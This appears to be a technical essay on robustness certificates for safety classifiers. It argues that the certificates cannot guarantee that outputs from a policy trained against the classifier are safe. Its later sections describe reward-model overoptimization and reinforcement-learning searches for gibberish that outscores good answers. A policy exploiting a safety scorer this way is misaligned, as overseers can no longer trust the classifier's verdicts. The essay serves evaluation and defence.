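# Local robustness certificates and the outputs of a policy trained against the certified classifier

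## What a robustness certificate promises, and what training a policy asks of it

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into labels, returns the same label at every point within a stated distance of a given input. Interest in such proofs goes back to 2013 and 2014, when two research groups found that a very small, deliberately chosen change to an input can make a trained classifier switch its label. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), describes a pattern that has repeated since, in which a new defence withstands the known attacks until a stronger or merely better-tuned attack weakens it. A certificate rules this out for the input it covers, because it proves that no attack within the stated distance can change the label.

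Robustness certificates were developed for cases where an attacker tampers with a picture before the classifier receives it. These proofs also look useful when a generative model is trained against the classifier. For example, a company may want its image generator to stop producing harmful pictures. It pays people to label pictures safe or unsafe, then uses the labels to train a safety classifier, which scores each picture and accepts it as safe if the score passes a threshold. The company then trains the generator against the classifier. The generator produces a picture, the classifier scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring pictures more likely. In reinforcement learning, a model trained this way is called a policy. A chatbot trained against a text classifier that scores its replies is also a policy.

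Suppose an engineer at the company computes certificates for the classifier at ten thousand labelled test pictures, called the anchors, and every proof succeeds. The company would like to conclude that any picture from the trained generator that the classifier accepts is safe. How far do the proofs support that conclusion?

### Why a learned model serves as the specification

Engineers normally use "specification" to mean a written statement of what a system must do. The company uses a classifier instead because nobody knows how to write that statement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems that come with quantitative safety guarantees, considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts well outside the conversation, so a formal definition would need a very detailed model of the world. One could instead require that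 the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but that would mean reading beliefs off a neural network, which is difficult when the network is a black box. "Harm" is also a vague word, and people disagree about the edge cases.

The proposal's three components are a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces the guarantee. It ranks ways of obtaining the specification from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (a complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts). Specifications that rely on learned models rank well below the top. At level 2, a black-box AI system interprets rules written in ordinary language. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula containing neural networks that tie human concepts to physical states of the world. The proposal also discusses reward learning, which fits a scoring function to data about human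 preferences, and describes two problems with it. Even unlimited data from most sources would not determine a single function, and the learned function is usually not interpretable. The company's safety classifier closely resembles this kind of learned function.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists several research programmes that aim to build AI systems guaranteed to meet their specification, or to meet it with a guaranteed probability. Any such guarantee inherits the errors of the specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* discusses this problem as Goodhart's law. A proxy for harm can track human judgement well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimizes the proxy. The paper also calls for specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that optimization has a stopping point. A threshold meets this requirement, unlike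 a score that training keeps raising after the picture has passed.

The specification in the example is a neural network with unknown errors, and a robustness certificate is one of the few guarantees anyone can prove about such a network.

### The definition

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for the anchor and $d$ for a distance between inputs. A certificate with radius $r$ at $x$ is a proof that

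$$d(x,x') \le r \;\Longrightarrow\; f(x') = f(x) \qquad \text{for every input } x'.$$

The certified radius is a distance $r$ from $x$ within which the label has been proved constant. The true distance from $x$ to the nearest input with another label may be larger, often much larger. Exact methods determine whether the label changes within $r$, but for networks with the common ReLU activation (which replaces negative values by zero) this problem is NP-complete, so computing time can grow very quickly with network size. Nearly everyone therefore uses conservative methods, which either prove that the label is constant within $r$ or give no result, and may give no result even when the label is constant.

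Brau and colleagues point out that neither robustness nor certifiability implies the other. Heavy data augmentation can make a network very hard to fool without providing any way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because the distance to its decision boundary has a closed-form formula, but that distance may be tiny.

What a certificate guarantees depends on the choice of distance $d$. For images, $d$ is usually the $\ell_2$ distance (the square root of the sum of squared changes to the pixel values) or the $\ell_\infty$ distance (the largest change to any single value). A certificate for one distance can guarantee almost nothing useful for the other.

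### Three ways to obtain a radius

The cheapest method divides a margin by a Lipschitz constant. The margin is the gap between the score of the winning label and that of the runner-up. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the most that the scores can change per unit of change in the input. If the scores can only change so fast, a wide gap takes some distance to close. For a score function $F$ with winning label $y$, and with distances in the $\ell_p$ norm, the radius is

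$$r = \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j\neq y} F_j(x)}{2^{1/q}\,L}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The formula includes the factor $2^{1/q}$ because the top class's score can fall while the runner-up's rises. The factor equals $\sqrt2$ for $\ell_2$ and 2 for $\ell_\infty$. A safety classifier with a single score $s$ and a threshold $\tau$ has only one score that can change, so the formula reduces to $|s(x)-\tau|/L$. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) starts from this two-label rule.

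A useful bound on $L$ is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound, but for an ordinary network the product is so large that the radius is close to zero. Researchers therefore build networks in which every layer has constant 1, typically by keeping the weight matrices orthogonal, and train them to produce wide margins. A wide margin alone is no evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues plot the inputs around one small photograph for two networks. The ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, which a change of about 0.07 can reduce to zero, while the network with a controlled constant has a certified radius of about 0.24.

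Randomized smoothing gets around the internals of the network altogether. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any base classifier $f$ and define a new classifier $g$, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times over and returns the label that $f$ gives most often. If the top label comes up with probability at least $p_A$ and every other label with probability at most $p_B$, then the label of $g$ is constant within the $\ell_2$ radius

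$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The proof considers the worst base classifier consistent with those probabilities. With two labels, that worst case has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the change. Moving the input by a distance $t$ then lowers the top label's probability from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - t/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $t < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. No better radius is possible from the probabilities alone.

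Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the engineer estimates it by sampling, and the certificate holds with a stated confidence (99.9 percent, say) rather than with certainty. The certificate also applies to $g$ and not to $f$, which is easy to miss in the company's situation. If the engineer certifies $g$ but the training algorithm rewards the generator with the score of $f$, the proofs are about a function that the training doesn't use.

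Most classifiers also do badly on noisy pictures, which makes $p_A$ small. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, a diffusion model that removes the noise before a pretrained classifier labels the picture. The theorem still applies, since the denoiser and classifier together form a base classifier. The paper also reports that the denoised pictures differ more from the originals as the noise grows, which lowers accuracy until the classifier is retrained to handle the difference.

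Bound propagation, the remaining method, pushes a whole region through the network layer by layer. The simplest version starts with an interval for every input value. For a layer $z = Wx+b$ and inputs between $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$, the new intervals run from

$$\underline{z} = W^{+}\underline{x} + W^{-}\overline{x} + b \quad\text{to}\quad \overline{z} = W^{+}\overline{x} + W^{-}\underline{x} + b,$$

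where $W^+$ and $W^-$ hold the positive and the negative entries of $W$. Activation functions such as ReLU map the endpoints to new endpoints. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, state the test at the end: the lowest possible score of the winning label must exceed the highest possible score of every rival. To turn this into a radius, the engineer repeats the test on larger and larger regions until it fails.

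Interval bounds are fast to compute but loose. In a small example from *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025), intervals give an output range of −56 to 32, while an exact solver finds −33.0 to 18.89. The output therefore stays below 20, but the interval bounds can't prove it. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains that methods that carry linear bounds through the network are tighter but slower than plain intervals, and that tuning the slopes of those bounds by gradient descent is tighter and slower still. The verifier in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) computes a linear lower bound on the quantity of interest and checks that the bound's minimum over the region is positive. If the check fails, it splits the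 region and tries again on the pieces.

### A worked radius

Suppose the company uses smoothing with $\sigma = 0.5$ on pictures whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. At one anchor, the samples support the claim that $g$'s base classifier accepts at least 95 percent of the noisy copies and so rejects at most 5 percent. The inverse normal values of these two bounds are 1.645 and −1.645, so the radius is $(\sigma/2) \times 3.29 = 0.25 \times 3.29 \approx 0.82$.

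Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 brightness steps in one pixel, or of 8 steps in a thousand pixels. A distance of 0.82, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by about half a brightness step. Brightening the whole picture by a tenth of the range doesn't change what it shows, but it moves the picture a distance of roughly 39, far outside the ball around the anchor (all the points within the radius).

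Taking more samples increases the certified radius less than one might hope. Suppose the base classifier accepts all 100,000 noisy copies of an input. If its true acceptance probability were $p$, this would happen with probability $p^{100000}$. Setting that equal to 0.001 gives a lower bound on $p$ of about 0.99993 at 99.9 percent confidence. The corresponding radius is about 1.9, the largest this sampling could certify at that confidence.

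Distance needs a different definition for the chatbot. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) extends smoothing to discrete inputs. The noise keeps each coordinate with some probability and otherwise replaces it with a different random value, and the radius is a number of changed coordinates, which for text would be a number of replaced words. Xie and Alanwar instead draw a box around each word's embedding (its representation as a list of numbers) that is large enough to include up to eight near-synonyms, so that one proof covers every combination of substitutions. The margin method is harder to apply to text because attention, the central operation of today's language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network built around attention, with certified radii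 comparable to those of convolutional image models.

The reliability of a radius also depends on how it was computed. The power method, a common way to compute a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes $L$ too small and the radius too large. Rounding is another source of error, since the theorems concern real numbers and the software works with finite precision. Brau and colleagues report that a flawed certifier certified a model as robust on 98.42 percent of a test set of handwritten digits, while attacks within the same radius changed labels more often than sound certificates would allow. Such errors can be fixed, and Xie and Alanwar, for instance, recheck most of their certificates with outward rounding. Anyone relying on a certificate should ask whether its computation accounts for these errors.

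### Certified accuracy is a figure about a test set

Papers usually summarize the radii as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. This is a lower bound on the classifier's true robustness on the test set. The share of inputs that a strong suite of attacks fails to break is an upper bound, so it can never be smaller than the certified share. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both.

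Cohen and colleagues (2019) were the first to achieve respectable certified accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Their smoothed classifiers reached about 49 percent at radius 0.5, 37 percent at radius 1, 19 percent at radius 2 and 12 percent at radius 3. Among methods without sampling, Hu and colleagues (2026) reached 41.2 percent at radius 36/255 (about 0.14) and 22.4 percent at radius 1, with networks of two billion parameters. Smoothing does better with a diffusion model placed before the classifier. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 67.0 percent at radius 1 and 42.2 percent at radius 2 for the best such method, which takes 36 minutes of computing per picture. The paper's own classifier is much faster and reaches 45.7 percent at radius 1,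 but that radius rests on an estimate of a Lipschitz constant where a proof would need an upper bound, so it shouldn't count as a certificate in the strict sense.

This is real progress, but it covers radii of 1 or 2, while the brighter copy of the same photograph lies at a distance of 39. It is also measured on a fixed set of inputs. Certified accuracy estimates how often a new input will be correctly labeled and have a certificate of radius $r$, provided it comes from the same distribution as the test set. A generator in training produces inputs from a different distribution, which changes with each update.

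### What the proofs establish and what the company needs

With the definitions in place, the question about the ten thousand anchors has a precise form. The engineer has proved this:

> For every anchor $x_i$, and for every $x'$ within $r_i$ of it, $f(x') = f(x_i)$.

The company needs this:

> For every output $y$ that the policy can produce, if $f$ accepts $y$, then $y$ is safe.

A robustness certificate covers only small balls around a fixed list of pictures, but training a policy against the classifier requires a guarantee over everything the generator might learn to make. In the robustness literature, an attacker stays close to a given picture because the altered version must still pass for the original. The generator doesn't start from any particular picture, and its reward doesn't depend on how far its output is from those on the list. A picture at a distance of 40 or 400 from all ten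 thousand of them receives the same reward as a nearby one with the same score.

An output may therefore lie in no certified ball, and then the first statement does not constrain the label $f$ gives it. A finite set of balls can in principle cover everything a policy produces, if the outputs and radii meet conditions that the engineer's ten thousand proofs do not establish. The engineer could also compute a new certificate at each new output, or use a classifier with a robustness guarantee over the whole input space.

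A certificate establishes that a label is constant, but a constant label can be wrong. Brau and colleagues observe that if a model is confidently wrong at $x$, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. For a safety classifier, the dangerous error is the false accept, where an unsafe output passes as safe. Human labels at the anchors catch some false accepts, but only at the centres of the balls. If a certificate for the chatbot's sentence "Never mix bleach with ammonia" allows one replaced word, the ball also contains "Always mix bleach with ammonia". The certificate guarantees that both sentences get the same label, so the classifier must be wrong about one of them.

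To get from the first statement to the second, the company would have to show that every accepted output lies within the certified radius of some accepted anchor, and that everything within that radius is safe. Neither condition implies the other. For example, a classifier that accepts every picture has an infinite certified radius at every anchor, so it meets the first condition, but it blocks no unsafe pictures. If nine in ten pictures in a test set are safe, this classifier's certified accuracy is 90 percent at any radius. A buyer should ask for the certified accuracy on the unsafe pictures alone, which in this case is zero.

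## Measuring how far a policy's outputs lie from the certified inputs

A certificate constrains the trained generator only when the generator's pictures fall inside a certified ball. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, point out that small regions around known inputs cover the input space sparsely, and that a network in use is highly likely to receive inputs outside them. An engineer can directly measure how often a given policy's outputs fall inside the balls around a given set of anchors.

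### The nearest-anchor check

The measurement takes three steps.

1. Sample outputs from the trained policy, using the prompts it will meet in deployment, and keep the outputs that the classifier accepts.
2. Compute the distance from each output $y$ to every anchor $x_i$, in the same metric $d$ that the proofs use, and record
$$m(y) = \min_i \bigl(d(y,x_i) - r_i\bigr).$$
3. Report the share of outputs with $m(y) \le 0$. These lie inside a certified ball, and the rest lie outside all of them.

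The formula subtracts each anchor's own radius because the radii differ, so an output can lie outside the ball of its nearest anchor but inside the larger ball of another. Ten thousand outputs and ten thousand anchors give a hundred million distances, which a graphics processor can compute quickly, so there is no need for an approximate search that might miss the right anchor. If none of the ten thousand outputs falls inside a ball, the true share of the policy's outputs that fall inside one is below about 0.03 percent at 95 percent confidence (three divided by the sample size).

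The same check should also be run on held-out test pictures, to show how rarely ordinary inputs fall inside the balls, and on pictures the generator made before training, to show how much training changed the result. The check also tests the certifier with no extra computation. An accepted output inside the ball of a rejected anchor contradicts the proof, so even one such case points to a bug or, with smoothing, to one of the rare certificates that the sampling got wrong.

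### Certified radii and the distances between pictures

For photographs, the share will usually be close to zero. Few ImageNet certificates reach an $\ell_2$ radius of 3, and even at that distance a 224-by-224-pixel picture typically differs from its anchor by only about two brightness steps per value. A generated picture inside such a ball is practically a copy of the anchor, so a high share would suggest that the anchors had leaked into the generator's training data.

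Distinct photographs lie much further apart. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the distance from each picture in several datasets to the nearest picture with a different label. These $\ell_2$ distances run from 3.61 to 18.57 in CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, and from 5.24 to 47.49 in Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures are 64 by 64. Enlarging a picture from 64 to 224 pixels a side multiplies $\ell_2$ distances by roughly 3.5, so the Tiny ImageNet range becomes about 18 to 166 on the scale of the ImageNet radii. An anchor with the same label may be closer, but only a near-duplicate would come within a distance of 3.

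The results are similar for $\ell_\infty$ distance. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) compares the radii normally used in robustness experiments with the smallest distance between training images of different classes. For CIFAR-10, the radius is 0.031 and the distance is 0.212. For a subset of ImageNet classes, the radius is 0.005 and the distance is 0.180, after excluding a few duplicate and very noisy images.

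Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier which assigns each picture to the closest class keeps its label constant within half the smallest of these gaps, so a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust. But the gaps matter for judging a policy because current certificates leave most of that space uncovered. The gaps also limit how large the certified balls could become with better methods. Two certified balls with different labels can't overlap, so the radii of a safe and an unsafe anchor can't add up to more than the distance between them.

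### Radii counted in changed words

Most certificates for text limit the number of changed words, and the certified limits are small. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) certified ChatGPT-3.5's answers by taking a majority vote over its answers to a thousand copies of each input, with random words replaced by near-synonyms. The average certified radius was 1.58 words on sentences from film reviews, 3.51 on news items and 1.16 on mathematical word problems. The better of two earlier methods reached 1.38, 3.08 and 0.92. Two independently written 300-word replies have the same word at only a few positions, so a new reply will differ from its nearest certified input by close to 300 words.

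The method deletes the less important words first, so these radii refer to the shortened text rather than the original. A change to the original could also alter which words are deleted.

Smoothing of this kind also has a built-in limit. Suppose it keeps $s$ of a text's $n$ words at random and hides or replaces the others. If someone changes $d$ words, the probability that at least one changed word is among those kept is

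$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

Changing $d$ words can lower the winning label's vote share by at most $\Delta$. With two labels, a certificate for $d$ words therefore requires a vote share above $\tfrac12 + \Delta$, which is possible only if $\Delta$ is below one half. For a 300-word reply and a desired radius of 100 words, keeping two words already gives $\Delta \approx 0.56$, so the classifier would have to reach the right verdict from a single word picked at random. A classifier that reads every word has $\Delta = 1$ and gets no certified radius, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes in deriving a similar certificate for classifying prompts as safe or harmful.

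Wang and colleagues multiply $\Delta$ by a factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, that measures how stable the predictions remain once synonyms fill the gaps. A smaller $\gamma$ gives a larger radius. The certificate is sound only if the bound on $\gamma$ is, so a buyer has reason to ask how the value was obtained.

Counting changed positions also measures distance poorly when texts differ in length. One extra word at the start of a reply shifts all the others, so nearly every position changes. *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies text under edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Edit distance suits a chatbot better because its replies vary in length, but a reply written from scratch is still hundreds of edits from any anchor.

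### Radii in an embedding space

Other certificates measure distance between embeddings, where a small distance can correspond to a change of wording. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, tested a small toxicity classifier that reads a comment word by word and updates a hidden state with a matrix $A$. Each step can multiply the accumulated uncertainty by as much as $\|A\|_\infty$, the largest row sum of absolute values in the matrix. With ordinary training this norm was 1.091, which compounds to a factor of about 260 over 64 words. A penalty during training reduced it to just below 1, which keeps the uncertainty bounded for comments of any length.

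At a radius of 0.0001 in every coordinate of every word's embedding, the penalty raised the certified share of correctly classified comments from 41 to 59 percent. At 0.002, the share rose from zero to 12.7 percent, but it was only 5.9 percent for toxic comments. Thapliyal also compared the radii with distances between actual words. The radius of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing, and 0.001 only reaches the closest synonyms. This rough comparison suggests that the ball of radius 0.0001, used for the 59 percent figure, contains hardly any text other than the comment itself.

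Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, came close to running the nearest-anchor check. They trained small classifiers to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and to recognise medical queries. They represented each sentence as a list of 30 numbers, drew a region around each of 3,400 identity questions and 989 medical queries, and tried to prove that the label stayed constant within each region. Then they generated new variants of the same sentences, mostly by introducing typos and by dropping, repeating or reordering words, and counted how many landed in any region.

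| Regions around the known sentences | Identity questions: regions proved | Identity questions: variants inside | Medical queries: regions proved | Medical queries: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes reaching 0.005 from the centre | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes reaching 0.05 from the centre | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes fitted around edited versions of each sentence | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

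Almost all the small cubes pass verification, but only ten of 11,209 new medical variants fell inside one. Cubes ten times as wide hold about a third of the variants, but the proofs mostly fail. Boxes shaped by the edits do better on both coverage and verification. With stronger verifiers and a classifier trained on such boxes, Casadio and colleagues verified 45 percent of the boxes for the identity questions and 88 percent for the medical queries.

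The shares inside count every region, proved or not, so the share inside proved regions is the same or lower. A policy's outputs would probably fall inside less often than the variants did, because the variants are light edits of the anchors, made with the same kinds of edit that shaped the boxes, whereas a policy writes its replies from scratch.

### How many balls the whole output space would need

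An obvious response to a low share is to certify more anchors. Simple counting shows how little this can achieve. Take replies of exactly 100 tokens (the words and word fragments a language model produces) from a vocabulary of 50,000, and suppose every certificate allows 5 changed tokens, more than the published averages. The number of possible replies is

$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}.$$

One ball contains every reply that differs from its anchor in at most 5 positions:

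$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{100}{k}\,49{,}999^{k} \approx 2.4\times10^{31}.$$

Even if no two balls overlapped, covering the space would take at least $3\times10^{438}$ of them. Also allowing insertions and deletions enlarges a ball to at most about $10^{35}$ texts, which barely changes the result. For 32-by-32-pixel images and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, the same reasoning gives at least $10^{3693}$ balls.

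Each new anchor adds at most one ball, so a trillion anchors would cover at most one part in $10^{426}$ of the replies. Larger radii wouldn't make the plan practical either. A trillion balls would suffice only if each certificate held with 97 of the 100 tokens changed, and a classifier that robust would be ignoring nearly all of its input.

Most of those $10^{470}$ strings are gibberish that no chatbot would write. But even if only ten tokens are plausible at each position, there are $10^{100}$ replies and about $4.5\times10^{12}$ in each ball, so the engineer still needs more than $10^{87}$ anchors. Using the chatbot's own replies as anchors covers those replies, but the next one will again differ from all of them in most positions. An image generator that builds each picture from a short list of random numbers can need far fewer anchors, because its pictures fill only a thin part of the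 pixel space.

### Choosing the metric

The choice of distance determines which outputs count as neighbours, and none of the usual choices follows meaning closely. Texts one word apart can have opposite meanings, like the two sentences about bleach and ammonia. Casadio and colleagues give the example of "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?", which share almost no words, yet a chatbot should treat them alike. Pixel distances have the same weakness. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows two changes to ImageNet photographs with equal $\ell_2$ size, one of which is imperceptible while the other alters what the picture shows.

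Embeddings are supposed to place texts with similar meanings close together, which would shorten the distance from a new reply to the nearest anchor, but current embeddings do this only partly. Casadio and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. For the identity questions and their smallest embedding model, 99 percent of the word-level edits, which include negations, scored above 0.6 against the original sentence, compared with only 67 percent of a language model's rephrasings. Some of the rephrasings had changed the meaning (two annotators judged that 20 and 24 percent of a sample no longer deserved the original label), so the embedding doesn't explain the whole difference.

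It is also hard to tell which texts a ball in embedding space contains. The embedding turns a text into a point, but there is no reverse map, and most points in the ball correspond to no text. The engineer can only embed candidate texts and check whether they fall inside the ball. Casadio and colleagues warn that a region meant to hold only safe sentences may also contain dangerous ones.

A metric that brings more outputs inside the balls tends to weaken the claim that everything inside a ball is safe. In an extreme case, the distance between two pictures is the difference between their classifier scores. The ball around a single high-scoring anchor then contains practically every accepted picture, and the nearest-anchor check finds nearly 100 percent of outputs inside a ball. But the claim that this ball contains only safe pictures is then the same as the claim that the classifier makes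 no false accepts, which is what the company wanted to check.

For this reason, the company should report a second number alongside the share of outputs inside the balls. Casadio and colleagues recommend reporting the embedding error, which is how often sentences of the wrong class fall inside a verified region. The company can estimate it by having people label a sample of the covered outputs. Suppose 40 percent of the chatbot's accepted replies fall inside a ball, and people judge 2 percent of these covered replies to be harmful. The certificates then guarantee nothing about the other 60 percent of accepted replies, and they guarantee that the classifier will keep accepting the harmful replies inside the balls.

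## Testing how the classifier behaves when a policy optimizes its score

The classifier may still be right about most outputs that lie outside every certified ball, and an engineer can measure how often it is. A fixed test set overestimates the classifier's accuracy because nobody picked its pictures for their high scores. Training favours outputs with high scores, so an unsafe output that the classifier happens to score well tends to become more likely. The engineer therefore has to measure the errors while a policy is optimizing the score.

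### How the test works

The test needs a judge that is more trustworthy than the classifier and isn't used in training. People are the obvious choice, but researchers who can't afford enough human labels use a larger model. The engineer saves a copy of the policy, then trains the policy against the fixed classifier and samples its outputs at regular intervals. The classifier and the judge score every sample, and the engineer plots their average scores against the policy's distance from the saved copy.

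The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the probability that the saved copy produces the output $y$, and $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the trained policy does. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of their ratio over the trained policy's outputs:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At 6 nats, training has made a typical output about 400 times more likely ($e^6 \approx 403$).

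A language model computes a probability for each token it writes, so the engineer can estimate the KL divergence of a chatbot directly from its replies. Many image generators instead start from noise and remove it in steps. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns each step into a draw from a normal distribution, which gives the divergence of that step in closed form. The sum over all steps is an upper bound on the divergence between the finished pictures.

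A cheaper version of the test needs no training. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the unchanged policy produces $n$ outputs and the engineer keeps the one with the highest classifier score. Take an output that scores better than a share $u$ of everything the policy produces. The procedure makes it $n u^{n-1}$ times more likely, because the other $n-1$ samples must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the kept outputs gives

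$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is about 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 nats for $n = 60{,}000$.

For a safety classifier, the engineer should also plot the share of accepted outputs that are false accepts, because it can grow while the judge's average score is still rising. The engineer should not use the same judge to choose between training runs. Keeping the run with the highest judge score also selects for the judge's errors, so a fresh judge then has to confirm the result.

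### The curves of Gao and colleagues

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran this test on language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The scorers were reward models, which are normally trained on people's preferences between pairs of replies. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimized policies against the smaller models. They treated the gold model's score as the true reward throughout.

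The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the true reward set to zero at the start, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the early gain per unit of $d$, and $\beta$ is the rate at which further optimization reduces that gain. For best-of-$n$, the true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The reinforcement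 learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then found that it held when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the true reward began to fall later in the optimization. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

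Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs that fall outside the range of the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after the added length stops helping. The nearest-anchor check tests for a similar gap between a policy's outputs and the certified inputs.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so a safe number of nats for one method can't be carried over to the other. The judge in this experiment was also closely related to the models under test, and related models tend to make the same mistakes. Outputs that fool both the judge and those models would count as successes, so the true decline may start earlier than the curves show.

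### What later work confirmed and changed

The rise and fall doesn't depend on a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization trains the policy directly on the human comparisons, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines for such methods at high KL divergence.

The initial rise in true reward does not always occur. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, this surface reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the surface reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. Training against a scorer that measures the wrong thing from the start may produce no early improvement in true reward.

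Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true rewards of the possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy with KL divergence at most $K$, whose only information about the rewards is $M$ comparisons, then satisfies

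$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all replies that are candidates for a given prompt. The limit from $K$ comes from an inequality that bounds the gain by $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$, and the best choice of $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The limit from $M$ has a simple explanation. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the best of $N$ normal draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average.

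Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the limit, and more data raises it very slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons raises the limit by only 8 percent.

Aouad and colleagues checked the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, using best-of-$n$ with $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak true reward, plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, and the square root of $M$ explained only 80.3 percent. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy, without training a policy or using human judges. The independence assumption is also strong, because it means that a label for one reply carries no information about similar replies.

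### Gibberish that outscores good answers

The curves show averages over fairly ordinary text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) looked for much more extreme failures, using reinforcement learning to search for text that a reward model scores highly but any reader would recognise as gibberish. The main model they attacked ranked first on a public benchmark for reward models.

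The target reward model gave an average reward of 17.48 to reference answers written by GPT-5 and 43.78 to the optimized gibberish. The test used eight gibberish responses to each of 100 prompts, and all 800 scored above the reference answer to the same prompt. Strings of random tokens averaged about −3.4, and none scored above the reference answer. A second reward model, built on a different language model, also scored most of the optimized gibberish above good answers.

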